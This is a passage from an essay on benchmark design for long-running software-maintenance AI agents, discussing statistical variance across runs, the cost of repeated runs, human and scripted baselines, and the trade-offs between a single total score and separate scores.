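A single twelve-week run gives little information about an agent's ability. If an agent meets 70% of requests on average and each one is independent, luck alone typically moves the result of one run by 13 percentage points. The real spread would be wider, since failures tend to cluster in the same runs. DepBench has far more tasks, and the 95% interval around its best score of 49.3% still runs from 42.5% to 56.1%.

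The control runs make this harder, because they are used to measure differences between averages. With five runs of each kind, the margin on the difference between two kinds is about 16 points either way, so the invented 16-point drop from churn would be borderline. The extra 12-point drop from combining churn and outages depends on all four averages, and distinguishing it from luck would take about 20 runs of each kind, or 80 in total. Even then, the 4-point drop from outages alone would be too small to distinguish from luck.

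Based on published figures, the 80 runs would cost roughly $27,000 for each model. Agents in Multi-step SWE spent a median of 45 minutes on each step after the first, so 12 requests would take about nine hours. Adding two hours for the first build, six for the dependency bumps (DepBench's limit is an hour each) and two for the outages brings one run of the shop to 19 hours. Epoch AI reported a gotree run that took 14 hours and cost $251, or about $18 an hour. At that rate, each run of the shop would cost about $340. A different model could easily cost several times more or less.

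SRE-Marathon's scoring method is worth copying here. Tian and colleagues record every alert, measurement and action in a sealed file and compute all the scores from it afterwards. If somebody finds a faulty test in week 5 of the shop's schedule, the designers can correct the score without repeating the runs. They can't correct for a faulty instruction this way, because the agent would have behaved differently with a correct one.

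None of the tests in the table has a group of engineers doing the same job under the same conditions. Epoch AI's figure for human work on gotree is an estimate with a very wide range. Engineers could skip idle time, as SCLATE does, but the work might still take each of them a month. At $100 an hour, five engineers would cost about $80,000, three times as much as the 80 agent runs. Hiring them only for the outages and two of the harder bumps would cost less.

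The agent could also be compared with a simple script that installs every dependency update that passes the shop's own tests and rolls back the latest release whenever an alert fires. In SRE-Marathon, a fixed table of responses to alerts came second overall, so an agent that can't beat such a script at keeping the shop open isn't adding much. The agent's code quality can be partly compared with that of the 473 human-maintained repositories Orlanski and colleagues measured, though few of them will resemble a twelve-week-old shop.

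### One total or several scores

The simplest total for the invented agent is the average of its five measures. If availability counts as 1 when the shop meets 99.9% and 0 when it doesn't, the total is 0.71. If the agent had been two minutes faster, the total would be 0.91. No customer would notice two minutes over twelve weeks, and a slow response from the model's servers could cause that delay. Giving partial credit for availability avoids this jump, but the designers still have to decide how many missed features equal an hour of downtime.

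Total scores can also hide the most important results. With Kimi K2.5 in SRE-Marathon, ReAct and RAG had nearly equal scores, but compared with having no agent, users were better off with ReAct and much worse off with RAG. Deng and colleagues needed separate counts to see that agents in SWE-Milestone keep adding features while old features stay broken.

There is still a case for a total score. If a test has five separate scores, each company can advertise the one where its model leads. Developers who train models on the test also need a single number to optimize. A total whose weights the designers fix in advance is harder to manipulate, even if those weights are debatable.

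If a run must pass every measure, nobody has to decide how much each one counts, but scores are lower. Under this rule, the best model in Multi-step SWE solved 18.5% of its attempts. A longer test with more conditions could leave every model near zero, with no way to tell them apart.

Money may be the most natural common unit for a shop. If it takes $100 an hour around the clock, 122 minutes of downtime lose about $203 in sales. An agent that missed the payment deadline and needed two days to recover would lose $4,800, almost 24 times as much. The dollar total seems a better guide to what went wrong than an average that weighs the two equally. But it leaves out security holes that nobody has exploited yet and tangled code that only the next maintainer will have to untangle, so those would still need separate scores.
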